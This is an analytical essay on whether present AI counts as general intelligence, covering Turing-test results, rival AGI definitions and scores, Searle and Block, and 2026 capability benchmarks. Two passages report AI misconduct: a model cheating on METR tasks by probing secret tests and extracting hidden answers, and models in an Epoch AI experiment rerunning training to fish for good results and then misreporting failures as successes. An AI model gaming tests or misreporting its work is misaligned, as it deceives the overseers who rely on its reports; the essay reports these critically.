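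The models needed the persona prompt to pass reliably, but the prompt only worked because they could already converse. The persona doesn't explain how they answered follow-up questions or kept their stories straight over 15 minutes, which ALICE and Eugene could not do.

### Why ELIZA tied with GPT-4o

Jones and Bergen concluded that the Turing test measures "humanlikeness", and measures intelligence only indirectly. More exactly, it measures how well a program fits the interrogator's idea of a person and avoids fitting their idea of an AI. In 1950, a lack of intelligence would have been the main sign of a machine. Computers have since become so good at sums, chess and factual questions that interrogators now look for personality and a natural style. Their expectations will keep changing, so the same program could do better or worse in a few years.

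ELIZA's result shows why win rates are a poor measure of intelligence. It won 23% of its games and GPT-4o won 21%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4.5 without a persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA either. Yet ELIZA is a keyword program from the 1960s, while the language models can write software and answer questions on almost any subject.

Some interrogators may have chosen ELIZA because they were gullible or inattentive (the ELIZA effect). But many said they chose it because it was too sarcastic or rude to be an AI. They had come to expect an AI to be helpful and well-informed, and ELIZA was neither. GPT-4o, with no character to play, got the same score as ELIZA, probably because it behaved too much like the AI they expected.

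GPT-4.5's results are even clearer evidence against using win rates to rank intelligence. Its score doubled when it received a persona, although its parameters stayed the same. The lower score would place it slightly below LLaMa and the higher score far above.

A high score is more informative than a low one, as Turing implied. A capable program may fail because nobody told it to stop sounding like an assistant, but a program with no grasp of the conversation has few ways to win consistently against real people. Even a high score covers only the abilities that interrogators chose to test. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in one game out of eight, so GPT-4.5 could pass without being tested on whether it could do a day's work.

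## Whether present AI already counts as strong AI

A language model can pass the Turing test without showing whether it could do a day's work, so judging whether it is strong AI means considering other abilities too. People who examined much the same models in 2025 and 2026 reached opposite conclusions, largely because they defined strong AI differently.

Definitions have varied from the start. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) traced the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain and can take over almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 for a book. The book's definition added some self-understanding, some autonomy and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system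 when it was built.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered AGI to be AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The paper objects that the iPhone has generated billions without being generally intelligent.

### The case that strong AI has arrived

In a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued that it does and that the evidence is clear (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). One of them, the linguist Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones.

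They started from a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and then asked how much we demand of people. They require breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, reported that they do not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking, or abilities beyond those of humans.

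They did not rely on a single test. Their evidence comes in three tiers:

- At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals in olympiads and solves PhD-level problems in several fields.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judged that the best language models had reached the first two and pointed out that few people reach the third. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

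The comment then replies to ten objections. The best known is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which recombines pieces of its training text and must therefore fail on anything new. According to Mindplex's *Turing's Ghost in the Machine* (2026), the four replied that models had solved new mathematical problems with no published solutions. This is a good reply because it shows that the objection's prediction was wrong.

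Critics also say that a language model understands only words and has no model of the world. Chen and colleagues answered that any system that can answer "what if" questions has a world model. A program that can predict what would happen to a full cup if somebody tilted the table would have some of this ability. Chen and colleagues added that the patterns in human language are rich enough to encode much of the structure of reality. Searle would reject this because he would regard the prediction about the cup as more symbols.

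The comment argued that requiring a body is a human prejudice, since we would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Readers of Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on a philosophy news site, thought this argument was too hasty. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking had a body and lived an independent life, and that critics care about bodies because an intelligent system has to respond to feedback from its surroundings. Daniel Story noted that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, so it is odd to call it prejudice to include moving around.

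The four answered the objection that models do not set their own goals by arguing that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even though it spoke only when asked a question. They also rejected the idea that general intelligence needs a sense of self. The oracle example shows that we would call a system intelligent even if it only answered questions, but not that such a system could replace an employee, who is also supposed to notice that something needs doing.

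Another common objection is that children learn from far less language than models do. The comment replies by comparing two chess masters who now play equally well, though one took ten years to reach that level and the other took one. It also says that evolution gave children billions of years of "pre-training". The chess comparison works for a skill already acquired, but learning is itself one of the abilities in dispute. Someone who needs ten years to learn a new filing system is a worse office worker than someone who needs a week.

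Models also make things up. Chen and colleagues replied that people have false memories and assert them confidently. A reader of Daily Nous answered that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which questions lie outside their expertise, but that you can't predict a model's errors this way. This matters in practical work, where you can check a colleague's doubtful answers if they tell you which ones are doubtful.

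The last two objections are that AI has not yet brought large economic benefits and that its intelligence is alien. The four regarded profit and efficiency as possible results of intelligence, not part of its definition. They also thought it unfair to dismiss a system for miscounting the letters in a word when it solves a difficult problem in bioengineering.

Most of these replies show that some human trait is not necessary for intelligence, which is easier than showing that models can do almost everything people can. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, complains similarly that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The complaint is fair, because an intelligence can be general merely by not being narrow. An ape has general intelligence in that sense, but nobody would say that it matches a person across the range of intellectual work.

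In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a reply he wrote with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. They accused people who announce that strong AI has arrived of weakening its definition. They wrote that the term used to imply flexible, reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, but now often means high scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

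The history partly supports them, since the book Legg named did list autonomy and new learning as requirements. But they also treated economic definitions as recent, although Gubrud's definition was about usefulness from the beginning. Some of their evidence is also outdated. They cited 2023 studies showing that AI could do few workplace tasks reliably, and they played down AI's mathematical proofs as recombinations of known techniques, a judgment that later results have undermined.

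### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues defined strong AI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The 33 authors included Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, an expert on the theory behind the scoring. That theory, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, came out of a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and divides those into many narrow ones.

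The scoring uses ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. A system that scores 100% has strong AI by this definition.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4% | 4% |
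| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each figure is a sum of smaller scores. For reasoning, a system can earn 2% for deduction, 4% for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2% for working out what other people know or believe, 1% for planning and 1% for adaptation. The adaptation task is a card-sorting game in which the player must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, beliefs and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, for a total of 7%.

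It scored zero for storing memories, on tasks that most people would find easy, such as summarizing the end of a story they read yesterday. For retrieval, it earned 4 of the 6 percentage points for producing ideas and words fluently, but none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts.

GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it was 57% of the way to strong AI, because the remaining points may be harder to get than the earlier ones and the total depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 earned 40 of the 50 points (80%) for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and retrieval, but only 17 of the other 50 (34%). A much higher score would be reasonable if the first five abilities matter most for intellectual work, but the score would have to be zero if a system is only as good as its weakest ability.

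Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth but acknowledged that other weights could be reasonable. They warned that a system with a score of 90% and no lasting memory would still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommended publishing the ten separate scores as well as the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also does not state whether a system has to perform only when prompted, which is the question in dispute in the Oracle of Delphi argument.

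These scores are also getting old. Later models would probably score higher, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still took its scores from the 2025 table in November 2026. People judge whether a system can do each task, so two graders could give the same model different totals.

### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

Google DeepMind proposed a different scale in 2023, which classifies systems by how well they perform and, separately, by whether they are narrow or general. In the table that ESSEC Metalab reproduced, an "emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person, and a "competent" one performs at least as well as the median skilled adult. Higher levels require a system to outperform 90%, 99% and finally all skilled adults.

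The table lists ChatGPT as emerging and general, and simple rule-based programs, which would include ALICE, as emerging and narrow. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) notes that no system had reached the competent general level when DeepMind's researchers wrote. That judgment was about the models of 2023 and can't be applied to those of 2026.

The levels did not include a procedure for measuring a system, and in March 2026 the company's researchers published one. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. Their procedure has three stages:

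1. Evaluators give the system many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that cannot have been in its training data.
2. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, they calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile with ten percentiles and no total score. The paper shows only invented examples, because good tests did not yet exist for attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition. One invented system scores above the human median in all ten faculties, and the researchers expect a real system like it to do well in many real-world situations.

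Most adults would fail to meet that standard, much as Chen and his colleagues would expect. If the ten faculties were independent, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. The real share should be higher, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, only about one adult in 11 would qualify.

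### How uneven can a general intelligence be?

However, GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories is a different kind of weakness from being at the 40th percentile, where a person can still remember what happened yesterday. The two camps could agree that a general intelligence may have uneven abilities and still disagree about how weak the worst of them can be.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine abilities far above ours with mistakes that few people would make. They argue that such mistakes do not by themselves rule out outstanding general intelligence. Humans look just as odd when judged by the abilities of a dolphin or a computer, since we can't communicate by echolocation or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

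They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. Since there is no neutral way to list and weight all possible goals, they think any single score is arbitrary, and that for every formula another equally plausible one would rank systems differently. This undermines the 57% figure, but it doesn't support the claim that present AI is already strong AI. They also argue that we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from excellent results on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, even if we can infer something about a person's.

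Evidence can show how weak a system's worst abilities are and which jobs they prevent it from doing. People still have to choose how many such jobs there can be before the system stops counting as strong AI, because evidence can't settle whether "almost all" cognitive tasks means 90% or 99%.

The dispute over memory is similar. David Duffy, another reader of Daily Nous, compared language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have great difficulty forming new memories, and doubted that the condition means a person is not generally intelligent. Few of us would say that a witty, well-informed patient had lost all general intelligence. But the patient might be unable to hold a job that requires remembering last week's meeting, so the amnesia matters a great deal if general intelligence is defined by the range of intellectual work someone can do.

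Developers can partly make up for a model's missing memory by giving it a very long text that includes notes on what it did earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" that hides the weakness, and say it fails when a task depends on days or weeks of experience. Evaluators can test that claim by giving systems long tasks.

Whether the notes should count as part of the system is a matter of definition. Burnell and colleagues would count built-in tools because people use AI with them, though they admit that this is like saying a calculator makes its owner more intelligent.

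The rival definitions differ less over bodies than the argument about Hawking suggests. Hendrycks and his colleagues left out physical abilities such as touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs. DeepMind's framework includes movement as one form of generation. A system with no hands can't do a plumber's work, but that counts against calling it strong AI only if the definition covers physical work.

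Whether a mind needs a body even for intellectual work is also a factual question. Discussing HAL, Harnad said that a child connects the word "ball" with things it can see and hold. If that connection is necessary for reasoning well about balls, systems that learned mostly from text should keep failing at questions about the physical world, however much text they get, and tests can check whether they do. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that models show substantial "functional understanding" in limited areas but lack the body and the continuous learning that would support humanlike understanding.

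### The Chinese Room

Searle's objection would still apply to a machine that scored perfectly on all these tests. In his 1980 paper, he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and can't tell it from meaningless squiggles. He also has a rule book in English that lists which Chinese symbols to hand out when he receives certain others, identifying them only by their shapes.

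He does not know that the people outside call one batch of symbols a story, another a set of questions, and the symbols he returns answers. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, which he understands. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, but in Chinese he is only doing what a computer does when it runs a program. Searle argued that if he can follow the whole program without understanding a word of Chinese, then running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

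The most common answer is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the paper he writes on. The whole system understands Chinese, and the man doesn't have to, just as a single brain cell doesn't have to understand English. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system but still not know that one of the symbols means "hamburger".

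Defenders of the systems reply think this begs the question. A man who had memorized enough rules to discuss anything in Chinese might have a second mind in his head, one that knew things he did not and could not tell him about them in English. Searle found that absurd. The idea is strange, but a man who can memorize billions of rules is strange too, so our intuitions about him may be unreliable.

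Another reply puts the program in a robot, with cameras and arms that connect its symbols to objects. Searle answered that the cameras would just send the man more symbols. Harnad, by contrast, thought that a connection with objects would supply much of what HAL lacked.

Turing had anticipated a more basic difficulty in 1950, when he replied to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson's claim that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be certain that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. Instead of arguing about this, he wrote, we usually observe the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Chen and colleagues likewise wrote that we don't peer inside people's heads to check that they understand.

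Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to other people when we say they have minds, not how we know they have them. He thought it had to be more than the right output. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. The comparison fails for some things, though. A simulated calculation gives a real sum, and a program that writes a correct proof has produced a real proof. If strong AI means the ability to do intellectual work, Searle has no objection, because he grants the machine all of that ability from the start.

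### Ned Block's lookup machine

The philosopher Ned Block made an argument in 1981 that bears more directly on intelligence. He imagined that programmers had listed every sensible typed conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. A machine could hold such a conversation using only this list.

1. The interrogator types a remark. The machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line.
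2. The interrogator types a second remark. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far, picks one of those and prints its next line.
3. The machine continues in the same way until the hour is up.

Block's hypothetical machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but he said that it had the intelligence of a toaster and that all the intelligence belonged to its programmers. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

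An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Steven Pinker estimates that there are about 10^20 sensible sentences of up to 20 words. If the interrogator may type any of them each time, the machine needs 10^20 replies for the first remark, 10^40 for the second and 10^80 for the fourth, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. A typical short game in Jones and Bergen's test had about four messages from each side. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which played in that test, has only 405 billion parameters, so it can't store a separate answer for each possible conversation. It must use a far more compact method that works for conversations it has never encountered.

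The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in the Daily Nous discussion that the size of Block's system doesn't matter, because Block needed only to show that an unintelligent system could in principle produce the right output. Maudlin added that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output can be much smaller than the universe.

He is right about Block's purpose. The machine is a counterexample to defining intelligence as good conversation, even if nobody can ever build it. But in his remark about language models, he assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to settle. If every physically possible system that converses well enough has to generalize, then good conversation is still strong evidence of the ability to generalize, which a lookup table lacks.

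### When the inner process matters

Maudlin also answered Turing's point about other people. We do judge them by their behavior, but we also know that they have brains like ours and grew up much as we did. He compared this to shopping for fruit. You can tell at a glance that an apple in a grocery store grew on a tree, but you couldn't if you knew that a lot of people had been making imitation fruit.

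An essay in Tech Policy Press makes the related objection that it is circular to build and evaluate a system with the same tests. Developers train language models to write as people do, so humanlike writing is weaker evidence of a mind in a model than it would be in an alien contacted by radio.

Closer inspection can, to some extent, distinguish imitation intelligence from real intelligence. Marcus and his co-authors described an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently even when told that the evidence was uncertain.

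The three used this to argue that similar output can come from different processes, and it does support them. But the researchers found the difference by looking at more output. If a process makes a system unreliable, people who test the system in enough situations will eventually see the problem in its behavior, and can then measure it and perhaps fix it. Researchers can also examine the calculations inside a model for signs that it has memorized an answer.

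None of this would persuade Searle, who asked whether a program that converses like a person understands what it says. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that his question has become less hypothetical now that real programs pass the Turing test, but their success has not made it easier to answer. People who only need to know whether a machine can do a job can leave that question open. They still have a practical reason to care how the machine produces its answers, because a student who has memorized last year's answers gets the same mark as one who understands the subject until the exam changes.

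## What present AI can and cannot do

By December 2026, AI could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, but the best model on a test of professional tax work failed about nine attempts in ten. Much of this contrast arises because AI does best where a computer can confirm that an answer is right, and is less dependable where a person has to judge the quality of the work.

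### Exams and mathematics

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, and the best model at the time answered 8% of them correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable could use software tools during the test, which probably accounts for some of the rise but not most of it. The exam doesn't show whether a model can come up with a good question, because experts wrote the questions.

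Tier 4, the top level of the research group Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level math problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

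The questions on tests like these have known answers, so a model may have seen those answers, or something close to them, in training. Having seen the answer can't explain a proof of an open problem. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859.

A month before, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, which almost certainly rules out a fast method. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody has to trust the model. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the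 proof uses a completely new construction. Her remark is hard to reconcile with the view that AI only recombines techniques it has seen.

Anthropic also reported that its new models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalizing a proof means rewriting an argument meant for people so that a computer can check it. This takes considerable skill, but mathematicians had already found the argument.

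Mathematics suits AI better than most work does because mathematicians had already picked out the famous problems and agreed on what would count as a solution. A system can attempt a proof thousands of times while a computer rejects the failures at almost no cost. Developers use the same kind of check in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. This training has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three of its measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

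### How METR measures the length of a task

A job usually takes longer than an exam question and involves many steps, any of which can go wrong. METR, a nonprofit organization that evaluates AI, therefore measures how long a task a model can handle. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure, which they called the 50% task-completion time horizon. It works like this:

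1. People with relevant expertise do each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates a time.
2. An AI agent, which is a model that can run programs and act on the results over many steps, attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.

One way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

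where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. Suppose that a model has a horizon of 12 hours and *β* is 0.8. It would complete 88% of one-hour tasks but only 25% of those that take a person 48 hours. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, would be just over two hours.

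A 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. The model may finish them in a fraction of that time. This doesn't mean it can replace a person for 12 hours, since it fails at the other half, and the tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of software work.

The time horizon grew quickly in 2026, but estimates of it became less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimated the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the newer model was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it could only guess how long people would need. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally.

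In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these cheating attempts.

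| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

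Outside analysts have looked for weaknesses in METR's method. The formula assumes that multiplying the human time by ten always makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early progress less impressive, but METR's assumption is close to Fithian's results in the range that matters for current models.

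*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human times would affect METR's results. If the times were all too high or too low by about as much as one person differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a reported 12 hours could be from about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, the analysis could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also distort the trend.

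METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was fast but had become harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

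### Software at work

*Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* (余, 2026) describes an Anthropic demonstration in which engineers gave Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and it produced an operating system. It coordinated more than 1,000 other agents that wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days without a break. The operating system started up on a laptop and had its own kernel, drivers for the disk, keyboard and network, permanent file storage, windows and a login screen. Anthropic also says that Claude writes more than 90% of the changes to the company's main codebase.

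A prototype only has to work in a demonstration, but software that people depend on also has to be easy for others to read and change. Passing automated tests doesn't guarantee this, so FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison, at 49.1%.

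In November 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, a post with figures on how agents perform when its own staff give them work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A manager who knew only the 46% figure would trust the agents too little with checking training runs and far too much with complex inference code.

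Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's tasks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimated that extending METR's trend would give the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes.

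The twelve-minute figure and the completion of nearly half of all tasks of two to four hours can both be true. If success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a system may succeed on 50% of tasks that take a couple of hours but reach 80% only on tasks that take a few minutes. Naam converted his figure of 26.7 hours from another index, and METR did not measure it.

He answers the serious objection that some real tasks are impossible. An employee may ask for something that can't be done, or leave out a file the agent needs. If 15% of requests were like that, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. METR removes such tasks from its tests when it finds them, but an office can't. Even so, impossible requests are unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. Newsroom America reported that OpenAI found its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's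 original ones.

### Office work

Programmers can run a program to see whether it works, but tax accountants have no such check on their work. The *DAYJOB* benchmark from Surge AI, a company that tests and trains models, includes 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files, covering individuals, partnerships, estates and international taxation. Agents have to go through a client's records and find issues the client may have overlooked. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%.

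A strict threshold can give mostly correct work a very low score. Suppose that each assignment has 40 criteria, that a model must meet at least 38 to pass, and that it meets each one 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass about 11% of attempts, close to Claude's score. At 95% per criterion, the pass rate would rise to 68%. So a model could be right about most of a tax return and still fail nearly every time, and a modest improvement could make it pass most of the time. The threshold is still reasonable, because a client doesn't want a return with five mistakes, and an accountant who has to find them may save little time by using the model.

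In a simpler comparison, Epoch AI gave its own work to six models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard the organization expects of an employee, including the two that led its general index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI is one small research group with unusual work, but its staff know AI well and had every chance to use the models properly.

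### Original research

Epoch AI also tested whether AI can make a discovery in AI research (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new way to improve a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. The researchers compared the models' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The technique came from a recent paper that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen.

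On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and correcting for this lowered the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from existing techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models nevertheless wrote up their work as a success. When they made no progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. Because results vary randomly between runs, this can make a useless method look good. If the true gain is zero, the best of ten runs will still be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above zero, where a standard deviation is the typical spread between runs. The transcripts show that both models had recognized the problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left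 its reruns out.

The newer models' training data probably included the human paper, which should have made the task much easier. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the paper's results, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

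Epoch AI set a demanding standard by comparing the models with the human method in one good paper rather than with a typical researcher's work. Researchers publish their successes, and many capable people given the same computing budget and no internet would also fail to produce a publishable technique. The models' dishonest write-ups are more damaging than their failure to match the human method, because somebody would have to recheck everything such a model reported.

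Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. This is limited evidence, since there were only two cases and the judges had written the competing papers. Still, the outcome supports *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay based on two case studies. The essay argues that benchmarks have encouraged too much optimism because their tasks are narrow and easy to verify.

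METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America also reported that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements about test design are hard to reconcile, unless a design can narrowly pass METR's bar without being one that METR would use.

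AI invented a new construction for the Unique Games Conjecture but failed to find a decent training technique. This may be partly because the systems were different, but the tasks also differed. A computer can reject a faulty proof immediately, whereas a training experiment is slow and expensive, and its result is partly noise. Whoever runs the experiments has to decide which results to believe and what to try next on a limited budget. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 made these decisions badly, and they had no equivalent of a proof checker to correct them.

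AI can still be very useful to researchers who make those decisions themselves. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes a similar division of labor at AI companies in general, where agents write code, run experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

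That arrangement may already have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to three times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

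A doubling of speed would not contradict the failures in Epoch AI's experiment. If AI did half the work on a project instantly, and people did the other half at their usual pace, including everything the AI couldn't do, the project would take half as long.

### Robots

General language models can now control robots, although they learned mainly from text. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With 100 attempts, the true rate could be from about 51% to 70%, and ten tasks are a small sample of what a body can do. A simulation also leaves out worn joints, slippery floors and many other problems that real robots face.

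Google DeepMind did better on a narrower job with models made for robots. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept in a real factory, which is more convincing than a simulation. But at that rate, a robot handling 500 parts in a shift would get 20 wrong, and someone would have to correct them. The parts and the workplace were also known in advance. Neither trial shows that a robot could make lunch in an unfamiliar kitchen.

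The results count against the strongest form of Harnad's doubt about HAL, that a program needs a body before its words can connect with things. A model trained mostly on text guided a body through many of its tasks. But it did so in a simulation and failed almost 40% of the time, so the results do not prove that text is enough to make that connection.

### Unfamiliar puzzles and memory

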